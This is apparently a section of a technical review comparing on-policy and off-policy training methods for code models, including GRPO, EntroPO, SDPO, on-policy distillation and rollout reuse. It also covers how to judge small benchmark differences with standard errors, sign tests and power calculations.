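Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes by treating each response as having two steps, in which the model chooses a strategy, such as sorting or checking every pair, and then tries to carry it out. Training changes how often the model chooses each strategy. On a new problem, the model favours strategies that worked on similar training problems, whether or not they suit the new one.

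In their simplified mathematical model, training keeps the best-supported strategies and eliminates the rest. The strategies it keeps retain their relative shares from before training. If S is the set that survives and M is the set that would solve the new problem, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

π_RL(M|x) = π₀(S ∩ M|x) / π₀(S|x)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of choosing a strategy in the given set.

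Suppose a model tries brute force on 90% of its attempts at a problem, a greedy method on 9.9% and dynamic programming on 0.1%, and only dynamic programming works. With 1,024 attempts, it has a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training eliminates brute force, dynamic programming's share rises to 1%, and at least one success in 1,024 attempts becomes almost certain. If training eliminates dynamic programming instead, the model can no longer solve the problem. In both cases, pass@1 changes by less than one percentage point.

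For this reason, pass@k at large k depends heavily on problems that a model solves about once in k tries. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this. For example, suppose training removes every workable strategy on at least 10% of a benchmark's problems, and the starting model has a success rate of 0.36% or lower on at most 2.5% of the benchmark's problems. Then the starting model's pass@1024 must be more than 5 points higher than the trained model's. A matching result covers gains from amplifying rare strategies. Conditions like these don't fit CodeContests, where each model left more than a third of the questions unsolved, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism there but doesn't predict the scores.

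Cheng and colleagues also looked for shifts in strategy directly. They drew 16 responses per question from the starting model and 16 from the one trained on mathematics, using 240 questions from six benchmarks, including CodeContests and LiveCodeBench. With the source of each response hidden, a language model described the strategy in each one and grouped the matching strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the starting model to 2.66 for the trained one, with the largest drops on the two programming benchmarks.

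One LiveCodeBench problem is to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. In 16 programs, the starting model used binary search in a sorted list eight times, nested loops six times and a third method twice. After training, it used binary search all 16 times. This is probably an improvement, since nested loops are slow on long lists. Losing variety reduces coverage only if some problem needs a strategy that the model no longer uses.

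### Strategies missing from the starting model's samples

Training also appeared to add strategies. Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) used a strategy that was absent from the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. For instance, one question is to find the places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 of the starting model's programs compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search.

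Sixteen samples are too few to show that a strategy is new, since one that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Cheng and colleagues don't report a second set of samples from the starting model for comparison. Their mathematical model can't show whether training adds new strategies either, because it assumes a fixed set of them.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond its apparent limits comes from artificial puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts Manufactoria, a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured pattern on a tape. It uses a programming language invented for these factories, so no model could have seen the language before. The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

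Training with GRPO on an all-or-nothing reward made no progress because no program passed all the tests. Sun, Cao and colleagues then rewarded each program according to the share of tests it passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. They then continued training it with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The finished model solved all the test puzzles.

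At 768 programs per step, those 450 steps produced about 346,000 programs. Even a success rate of 0.1% would have supplied about 350 passing programs to learn from. The partial reward therefore only had to make success possible, and training on repeated samples could then raise the success rate. Switching back to the stricter reward also removed the incentive to write programs that pass most but not all tests.

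These puzzles are unusually well suited to training, though. The 742 training puzzles and the test puzzles all belong to one family, so a single good strategy solves every one. Contest problems vary much more. The experiment shows that a model can still learn to solve a problem it failed in 128 attempts, but not how often this happens in ordinary training on code.

### An entropy term to keep programs varied

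If training narrows the range of programs a model writes, the loss could be designed to counteract this. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with EntroPO, which has versions based on DPO and KTO. EntroPO is for coding agents, which work on a program over many steps by searching files, running commands and editing code.

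The entropy of a policy is higher when it spreads probability over more outputs. EntroPO looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − γ KL(π‖π_ref) + λ H(π)

where r is the reward, H is the entropy, and γ and λ are positive constants. With ζ = γ + λ, the loss for a passing run y⁺ and a failing run y⁻ is

L = −log σ( ζ log [ π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ] − γ log [ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

When λ is zero, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Yu and colleagues use γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, so the loss weights the policy's probabilities slightly more than the reference model's.

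The optimal policy under ordinary DPO multiplies the reference model's probability of every passing output by the same factor. If the reference model writes one correct program 1,000 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. With EntroPO's settings, that ratio falls to about 530. From the first update, the entropy term also shifts training towards passing runs that the model is less likely to produce. Ordinary DPO starts by giving every pair a weight of 0.5. EntroPO raises the weight to 0.73 if the passing run's log-probability is 100 below the failing run's, and lowers it to 0.27 if it is 100 above. Gaps this large are possible when runs contain thousands of tokens.

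Yu and colleagues tested EntroPO on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to fix real issues in open-source software and its fixes are checked by running tests. They first used SFT to train each model on successful runs by a stronger teacher model, GLM-4.5. They then collected runs from both the student (on-policy) and the teacher (off-policy), labelled them by running tests, and trained on this fixed set of preference data. For the KTO version, the table gives the percentage of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues checked by people.

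| Model | Start | SFT | EntroPO | EntroPO, best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 |

For the last column, the agent attempted each issue 16 times, and one attempt was selected for submission using tests, a trained judge and a rule about run length. These scores therefore depend on this selection as well as on coverage, and are lower than pass@16 would be.

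Comparing EntroPO with ordinary multi-turn DPO and KTO isolates the effect of the entropy term, because the gains over SFT also include the effect of ordinary preference training. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, both EntroPO versions did better than their ordinary counterparts with a single run, and their lead grew as runs increased to 16. EntroPO also made runs on the same issue less alike. Their average similarity, measured from a model's internal representations, was 0.86 with EntroPO's DPO version and 0.91 with ordinary DPO. Raising the sampling temperature of the ordinary KTO model did not produce the same benefit.

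Yu and colleagues suggest that their offline method can beat online reinforcement learning, because their best run resolved 60.4% of the issues, compared with 58.8% for DeepSWE, an agent trained online. But the two agents started from different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training methods. The experiments also stop at 16 runs, far fewer than the number at which Coder-R1 and Cheng and colleagues' code-trained model are known to have fallen behind their starting models.

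### Why the findings on coverage differ

Cheng and colleagues' other results show that many things affect whether training raises or lowers pass@1024. The table gives these scores for two starting models. The two AIME sets are competition mathematics, and BoxNet is a planning task about moving boxes.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B: start | Mathematics | Mathematics and code | Gemma-3-12B: start | Mathematics |
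|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| BoxNet | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Adding code to Qwen's training lowered its coverage on CodeContests but raised it on the other three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, training on the same mathematics problems helped Qwen but hurt Gemma. However, each AIME set has only 30 questions. Qwen's changes after mathematics training came from four questions, three of which depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024.

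BoxNet shows the clearest gains. Both models had low coverage there before training, so there were many more problems they could learn to solve than rare successes they could lose. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet nearly doubled while its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, because it solved more problems but was less reliable on those it could already solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found a related pattern in mathematics, where losses at large k were clearest on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. It attributes these losses to overtraining. If that is right, dropping problems that the policy already solves easily, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did for AceReason, could help protect coverage.

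AceReason's lead at 1,024 attempts may also come partly from its distilled starting model, but DeepCoder had one too, so starting from a distilled model does not guarantee a gain. The two training runs also differed in other ways, and no experiment separates the causes.

Some of the disagreement comes only from the choice of k. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), GRPO with a reward for correct fixes raised an agent's pass@1 on 270 held-out SWE-bench issues from 35.2% to 39.6%, and its pass@8 from 51.1% to 56.7%. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues, who also expect trained models to lead at small k. On CodeContests, the model trained on mathematics and code would look better than its starting model in any test that stopped at 64 programs per problem.

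### Few comparisons with another model's programs

Most of these experiments compare a trained model with the same model before training, not with a copy trained on another model's programs. A loss of coverage after reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that off-policy data would have preserved it.

Yue and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, but in mathematics. They compared two models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other on R1's outputs. The distilled model solved more problems than the starting model at every k, and they conclude that distillation can teach new ways of reasoning while reinforcement learning cannot. However, the two models differed in more than the source of the answers, because R1's outputs also provided far more training data and much longer reasoning.

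Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT on 40,000 mathematics solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. In their tests of general performance, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. But SFT cut the CodeContests score from 21.0% to 11.9%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 23.6%. They attribute this to SFT reinforcing only the strategies the teacher used, while reinforcement learning can reinforce any that work. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT, which could have caused much of the drop by itself. They did not measure the SFT model's coverage at large k, and they trained it on mathematics solutions rather than programs labelled by tests.

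The variety of a model's outputs gives some indirect evidence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied published versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks, three of them on code. It drew 16 answers per question and measured how much they differed in meaning. SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers removed 62% of the original variety, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the starting model removed only 7%. A later version trained on outputs from a wider range of models recovered some of the variety, which suggests that using only two teachers caused part of the loss.

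A model can produce less varied programs without solving fewer problems across many attempts. On MBPP, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the loss of variety remained when they compared correct programs alone, so most of it came from producing fewer kinds of wrong program. The models trained directly with reinforcement learning had also improved much less on some tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 49% to 61% correctly with one attempt, against 93% for the model trained first on the teachers' outputs. With 16 attempts, every version reached 94% to 97%.

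## Mixed designs: own programs with added guidance, and another model's programs reused

The methods compared so far differ in how much a model learns from each program, as well as in who wrote it. GRPO gives each program a single reward, which applies equally to all its tokens. SFT on a stronger model's solutions gives dense feedback, meaning that every token has its own target. If one method beats the other, either difference could be the reason. Methods from 2025 and 2026 combine these properties in new ways, for instance by scoring every token of the policy's own programs. (Labels on single functions, as in Step-KTOder, are a step in that direction.)

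### A model that re-scores its own failing program

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), in which one model is both student and teacher. The student writes a program from the problem alone. The teacher is the same model with the error message or failed tests added to its prompt, along with a passing program from the student's other attempts if there is one. The teacher only computes how likely each token of the student's program is, given this extra information, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

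In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function returning all numbers from 1 to n. Its program returned `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's range stops just before its second argument, so the correction is to delete "+ 1". With the feedback in its prompt, the model gave most of the original program about the same probabilities as before, but the probabilities changed where the range ends.

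For a program y and feedback f, the loss is

L_SDPO = Σₜ KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, f, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the program up to token t. The update treats the teacher's distribution as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the reverse. Each possible next token v then has its own advantage:

Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v|x, f, y_<t) / π(v|x, y_<t) ]

Suppose that after "n" the student gives "+" a probability of 0.95 and ")" a probability of 0.04, while the teacher gives them 0.10 and 0.88. The advantage is about −2.3 for "+" and 3.1 for ")", so the update makes the mistaken "+" less likely and the correct ")" more likely. The advantage is close to zero for "def", to which both models give a probability near 1. If the same program failed in the earlier GRPO example, where 4 of 16 programs passed, every token would have an advantage of −0.58, including those in the correct first line.

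Feedback during training looks like the messages on the LeetCode website. One program split a string of 0s and 1s into characters and then tried to add them as numbers. The feedback gave the type of error, the line and the input that caused the crash, "11000", but omitted that the program was also too slow for long strings.

### Results on LiveCodeBench

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning, on the 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO, which gives SDPO a lead of about ten problems. These are averages over three seeds, with a standard deviation below one point for each method. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many programs, and its lead was clearest on medium and hard problems.

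However, the model was tested on the problems it had trained on, and training used a random half of the tests that determined the final score. The model wrote 256 programs per step for 80 steps, or about 156 for each problem. GRPO had the same help, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but it doesn't show which would do better on new problems. SDPO's score also can't be fairly compared with the 40.5% that Claude Sonnet 4 achieved without this practice.

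SDPO also needs a model that can make good use of feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small with the smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. With Qwen3-0.6B, mixing the two methods' advantage estimates, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, worked much better than SDPO alone. With Qwen3-8B, the same mixture was slightly worse than SDPO.

### What the extra guidance contributed

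Hübotter and colleagues tested whether the information in the feedback helps SDPO even without token-level scores. They averaged SDPO's advantages over each program's tokens, leaving one number per program as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and full SDPO did better than both, so the information and the token-level scores each helped.

They also varied what the teacher saw. The table gives accuracy as percentages.

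| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Test results or error message | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A passing program by the student | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the student's failed program | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Giving the teacher test results in addition to a passing program barely changed how often it could write a correct program, but raised the student's final accuracy by 5.7 points. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how useful its token scores are.

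In another experiment, the teacher wrote new programs using the feedback, and the student learned from the passing ones through SFT. This took twice as many generated programs as SDPO but reached only 42.7%. The teacher was fixed, but SDPO with a fixed teacher still reached 48.8%, so this does not explain the gap. The result supports training on the student's own programs, although SFT also left out the failed programs and used a different loss.

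### Problems with no successes to learn from

GRPO learns nothing from a group of programs that all fail, whereas SDPO can still learn from their error messages. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine very hard problems, each of which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving at least once in 64 attempts. They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem, 16 programs at a time. The initial teacher solved none of the nine, even with one round of feedback.

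Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model had a 41.5% chance of success, and showing the unchanged model its earlier feedback in a long conversation succeeded in 35.6% of runs. SDPO reached a 22% chance of success with about a third as many attempts as either alternative. But when failed runs are counted as 2,750 attempts, SDPO averaged 1,739 attempts and repeated sampling averaged 2,180, only a 1.2-fold improvement. SDPO was faster on five problems and slower on four.

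The 41.5% figure for repeated sampling rests on only four successful programs. The reported averages imply that, with 2,944 programs sampled per problem, exactly one passed on each of four problems and none passed on the other five. A random 2,750 of the 2,944 programs would include a problem's only success 93% of the time, and four-ninths of 93% is 41.5%. One passing program on each of two of the unsolved problems would have raised the figure to 62%, above SDPO's. SDPO did solve one problem that neither alternative solved, with its first success after 321 attempts. This makes it a promising way to learn from failures, but nine problems are too few to measure its advantage reliably.

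### The same questions with different authors and feedback

He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, compared several combinations of author and feedback using the same 15,000 programming questions and equal computation. Their own method, SD-Zero, has two stages. First, the model revises its responses, given only whether each was right or wrong, and trains on about 6,000 successful revisions. The resulting model then serves as a fixed teacher, which receives each new response with its right-or-wrong label and scores every token much as in SDPO.

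The table gives accuracy with one attempt, averaged over eight attempts per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: Codeforces | Qwen3-4B: LiveCodeBench | Olmo-3-7B: Codeforces | Olmo-3-7B: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 61.8 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 49.1 | 57.2 | 31.7 | 41.0 |
| SFT on own correct solutions | 50.9 | 68.0 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| GRPO | 52.2 | 62.6 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
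| Own attempts, scored with R1's solutions in view | 49.3 | 59.2 | 33.5 | 42.3 |
| SD-Zero, first stage | 52.7 | 74.4 | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| SD-Zero, both stages | 56.1 | 82.6 | 43.5 | 57.8 |

The two SFT rows are the most useful for judging how much it matters who wrote the solutions, because both methods imitate whole solutions. Training on the models' own solutions gave scores 1.8 to 10.8 points higher than training on R1's, a much larger advantage than in most of the earlier comparisons. However, these models had already been trained extensively before the experiment, so they may have had less to learn from R1 than the base models behind AceReason, which improved greatly by imitating R1.

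Dense, token-level feedback did not always improve results. When the teacher was given R1's solutions and scored the model's own attempts, all four results were worse than GRPO's. SD-Zero's second stage, which also uses token-level scores, improved three of the four results but lowered Olmo's LiveCodeBench score by 1.8 points. The value of these scores therefore depends on what information the teacher has and how well it uses that information.

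### Token scores from a stronger model

A separate, stronger model can also score the student's tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes this method, in which the student writes a response and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. With π_T for the teacher, the loss is a reverse KL divergence:

L = E[ Σₜ ( log π(yₜ|x, y_<t) − log π_T(yₜ|x, y_<t) ) ]

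where the average is over responses y from the student. A token's advantage is minus the difference inside the sum, so tokens that the teacher finds less likely than the student does become less probable. The teacher only has to process the finished response once, which is much cheaper than writing its own.

In one example, the student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. The low scores fell on the words that began the faulty reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from that reasoning. The same could happen in a program where one bad choice of algorithm leads to many sensible lines of code.

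On-policy distillation does not need to run programs. Its scores measure agreement with the teacher, so a correct program could score badly if it used an approach the teacher rarely takes. Training could also use test results as a second source of feedback, but Thinking Machines Lab left this for future work.

The main tests were in mathematics and on an assistant for company documents, not in code. The mathematics test started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 examples. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines Lab estimated by extrapolation, without running the training, that SFT would need 2 million examples to reach 70%. That would take about 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and 30 times as much if they had to be generated.

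The lab also cites the Qwen team's comparison, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours. In another test, a student matched its teacher using 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning had used to train the teacher, though this saving requires a teacher that has already been trained.

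Much of the efficiency may come from the teacher's scores rather than from the student writing the text. In distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, students did about as well on the target tasks when trained on the teacher's text as when trained on their own.

### Extra exercises alongside on-policy training

A policy can also learn from its own programs and from other data in the same run. OORL, which Wu, Ming and colleagues (2025) describe in *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding*, trains Qwen3-8B to translate programs between languages. The on-policy part rewards translations that pass unit tests. The off-policy part uses intermediate representations, the low-level code a compiler produces while converting source code to machine instructions.

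One source program can have several equivalent representations. For example, a compiler may replace a loop that adds up the numbers below n with a formula for the total. GEPO, the off-policy loss in OORL, compares a group of correct representations with a group of incorrect ones:

L_GEPO = −log σ( β [ mean r(correct) − mean r(incorrect) ] ) + λ Var[ r(correct) ]

Here r is the log-ratio used in DPO. The last term penalises differences in r among correct versions. If two correct versions have log-ratios of 2 and 0, their average is 1 and their variance is 1. Log-ratios of 1 and 1 have the same average but no variance, so they incur no penalty.

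| Training | MultiPL-E | CrossPLEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.06 | 50.96 |
| On-policy only | 73.60 | 58.46 |
| On-policy and DPO | 73.48 | 58.70 |
| On-policy and GEPO | 76.31 | 63.15 |

MultiPL-E tests code generation in eight languages, and CrossPLEval tests translation among eleven. Adding DPO to on-policy training made almost no difference, while adding GEPO gained 2.7 points on MultiPL-E and 4.7 on CrossPLEval. Off-policy data can therefore add information that pass or fail labels miss, if the loss uses it. The experiment does not show whether the gain came from comparing groups or from the variance term.

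The extra exercises can also come from the policy's own failures. *CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave a model its failed programs and asked it to predict the final value of each variable. Suppose a program should add the numbers from 1 to 4, but its loop stops at 3, so the loop variable ends at 3 and the total at 6. A model that predicts 3 and 10 gets one of the two values right and earns a reward of 0.5. These exercises made up 40% of each batch, and the rest was ordinary code generation.

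Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on HumanEval, LeetCode and LiveCodeBench was 57.8% before training, 60.9% after GRPO and 63.7% after GRPO with the exercises. Exercises built from programs that failed during training worked better than exercises prepared beforehand. They also worked better than exercises built from a random mixture of passing and failing programs, which were too easy for the model. Exercises that asked only for a program's output were less effective than those that also asked for its variables.

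Jiang and colleagues take this as support for on-policy exercises. Fresh failures probably match the model's current weaknesses better, but the prepared exercises may also have been easier or come from different programs, which could explain some of the difference.

### Reusing a teacher's training samples

Reinforcement learning produces many programs that developers normally discard. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, used such programs to train other models. Their teacher for code, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 61,440 programs during 120 steps of GRPO. The usual approach is to have the finished teacher write new solutions, which here meant another 163,840 programs.

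The selection rule uses records that GRPO already keeps. If every saved program for a problem passed, the student trains with SFT on the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher. If some passed and some failed, the student later trains with DPO on the most probable passing program and the most probable failing one, starting with the easiest problems. The rule leaves out problems with no passing program. For code, this gave 338 SFT examples and 2,914 preference pairs.

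The table gives accuracy on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in that order.

| Student | Start | SFT on new solutions | SFT on random saved programs | Selected saved programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4 / 14.0 | 22.8 / 17.5 | 8.5 / 4.2 | 21.3 / 23.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 17.6 / 30.0 | 44.4 / 55.1 | 41.0 / 50.8 | 43.4 / 51.0 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 25.7 / 23.5 | 21.4 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 21.0 | 28.4 / 26.0 |
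| Qwen3-4B | 50.2 / 48.8 | 76.8 / 65.5 | 73.9 / 64.4 | 76.4 / 65.0 |

On average, the selected programs did 0.9 points better than new solutions. They were slightly or moderately worse in five of the eight comparisons, and two large gains account for the positive average. Each result comes from a single training run. Still, reuse roughly matched the usual approach while using about a fifth as many problems and no new programs from the teacher.

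In mathematics, Tiwari and colleagues found that DPO worked worst for students that initially gave the preferred answers a very low probability. Starting with SFT helped, raising one such student, Gemma-2-2B, from 4.3% to 17.1% on 500 problems. Choosing the correct answers with the highest probability under each student, rather than under the teacher, also improved results by about one point, though not in code. Outside data may therefore be more useful when it is close to what the student would generate.

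The student in the Qwen3-4B row started from the same model as the teacher, so its results can be compared with those of on-policy training. The teacher trained with GRPO on its own fresh programs and reached 74.9% on HumanEval+ and 63.8% on MBPP+. The student then trained on a selection of those programs and reached 76.4% and 65.0%. The stored programs were thus at least as useful to the student as fresh ones had been to the teacher, though only on-policy training could have produced them.

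## Small benchmarks, single runs and relative percentages

Many of the differences between training methods amount to a few problems on one benchmark after a single training run. For instance, the student trained on stored GRPO programs solved only two or three more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems than its teacher. Such figures can be accurate and still make a gain look larger or more certain than it is.

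### Relative and absolute gains

Nechnech and colleagues report that function labels improved on the untrained model by up to 26.7% on BigCodeBench Hard. That figure comes from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score rose from 10.1% to 12.8%, or from 15 to 19 of the 148 tasks. The four extra tasks are 26.7% of the original 15 but 2.7% of the whole benchmark. They would be a 4% gain for a model that started with 100 solved tasks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reported 11.5% improvement over ordinary KTO is one extra task, ten instead of nine.

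Relative percentages can also reverse the order of two gains. In PLUM, Zhang and colleagues report that Magicoder-DS gained 266.7% on medium LiveCodeBench problems and 58.0% on easy ones. But its medium score rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 3.6% to 13.1%, while its easy score rose by 20.4, from 35.2% to 55.6%. On hard problems, CodeQwen1.5's gain of 230% is a rise from 0.9% to 3%. Magicoder-DS's relative gain on these problems is undefined because it started from 0.0% and rose to 2.2%.

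### The standard error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be. For a pass rate p on n problems, with one program per problem, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 12% on the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench Hard has a standard error of 2.7 points, and a score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the interval for the 12% score runs from about 7% to 17%.

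Greedy decoding makes the score nearly repeatable on the same 148 tasks, but it does not remove this uncertainty, because another 148 tasks would still give a different score.

If two models were evaluated on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 10.1% and 12.8% on 148 tasks each, that is 3.7 points, more than the 2.7-point gain.

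### Counting the problems on which two models differ

That calculation is too pessimistic when both models attempt the same problems. Problems that both solve or both fail contribute nothing to the difference, so only the problems on which they disagree matter. If the models disagree on a share d of the problems and their pass rates differ by δ, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( (d − δ²) / n )

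In the CodeContests experiment with 1,024 programs per problem, training on mathematics and code lost 22 of the 377 problems and gained 12. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, or 3.5 if we ignore the pairing.

A sign test can be applied to the 22 losses and 12 gains. If training made no difference to coverage overall, each changed problem would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of 12 or fewer gains among the 34 would be 6.1%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.12. The net loss is therefore only suggestive, since a split of at least 24 to 10 would have been needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Cheng and colleagues ran an equivalent test on each of their AIME sets, where two questions had changed in the same direction, and got p = 0.5.

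The published totals for the gain from 15 to 19 tasks do not show how many tasks changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail. Even in the most favourable case, where the trained model gained four tasks and lost none, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the gain could not have been significant at the 0.05 level. The same is true of the four-problem gap between training DeepSeek-Coder on Qwen's programs and training it on its own.

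Averaging several benchmarks reduces noise less than it seems to if they share problems. PLUM compares sources of training programs by averaging scores on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions. The extended versions reuse problems from the originals, so there are only about half as many distinct problems as problem scores. If two trained models disagree on 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference in this average is about 1.5 points. Three of the four leads for training on a model's own programs were far smaller than that.

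Yet all four models did best with their own programs. If the source made no difference, a model's own programs would rank first among the five sources one time in five. The chance of this happening for all four models is 1 in 625 if they are independent, or 1 in 25 if the three relatives of DeepSeek-Coder count as one model. Agreement between experiments can therefore be better evidence than any single gap, provided the experiments are independent.

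### How many problems a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real gain of a given size. With one program per problem from each model, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (d − δ²) / δ²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to a power of 80%. Suppose that training adds 2 points and the two models disagree on 10% of problems. Then n is 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,950 problems. Turning the formula round gives the smallest gain that each benchmark can detect with 80% power, again at 10% disagreement.

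| Benchmark | Problems | Smallest detectable gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench Hard | 148 | 7.1 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, releases 4 and 5 | 268 | 5.3 |
| MBPP | 378 | 4.5 |
| BigCodeBench Full | 1,140 | 2.6 |

Few of the differences between training on a model's own programs and training on another model's are this large. Two lightly trained copies of one model may disagree on fewer problems, which makes smaller gains detectable. At 2% disagreement, a gain of 2.4 points could be detected on the 268 LiveCodeBench problems.

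Unrelated models usually disagree more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference on a problem is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 50%, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 4,900 problems.

Researchers can also have the model write several programs per problem and average the results. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of problems, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging reduces only prediction noise. In Miller's example with 198 problems, going from one answer per problem to ten reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

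Pairing two models' results on the same problems cancels much of the data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. Wang found that prediction noise, which comes from sampling and is reduced by averaging, was then usually the larger part. *CRUXEval* (2024) attributes an error of about 1.5 points to the choice of its 800 problems about reading and running code and only 0.2 to sampling, but those errors are for single models and so understate the value of averaging in a paired comparison. For HumanEval with models at about 50%, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 with only one of them, and 2 to 4 with both.

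Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated samples. If training raises a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly from 49% to 51%, its score on that question under greedy decoding jumps from 0 to 1. Miller shows that greedy decoding can triple the variance that comes from the choice of questions, which averaging over repeated samples cannot remove.

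### Training seeds and chosen checkpoints

These calculations can show that two finished models differ, but not that the training method caused the difference. The same method produces a different model with each random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. On one benchmark, Wang found that models differing only in their training seed had significantly different scores more often than chance would predict.

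In the three-seed runs by Nechnech and colleagues, KTO with function labels beat ordinary KTO every time on both BigCodeBench Hard and LiveCodeBench, by averages of 1.5 and 1.4 points. On the other five benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points. A lucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain the two gains. But every run used the same test problems, so repeating the runs does not reduce data noise.

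The repeated runs also show a slight upward bias in the main results. For the version with function labels, the single run in the main table scored at least as high as the three-seed average on all seven benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the single run scored 12.7% and the average was 12.3%, which reduces the relative improvement over the untrained model from 27% to 23%.

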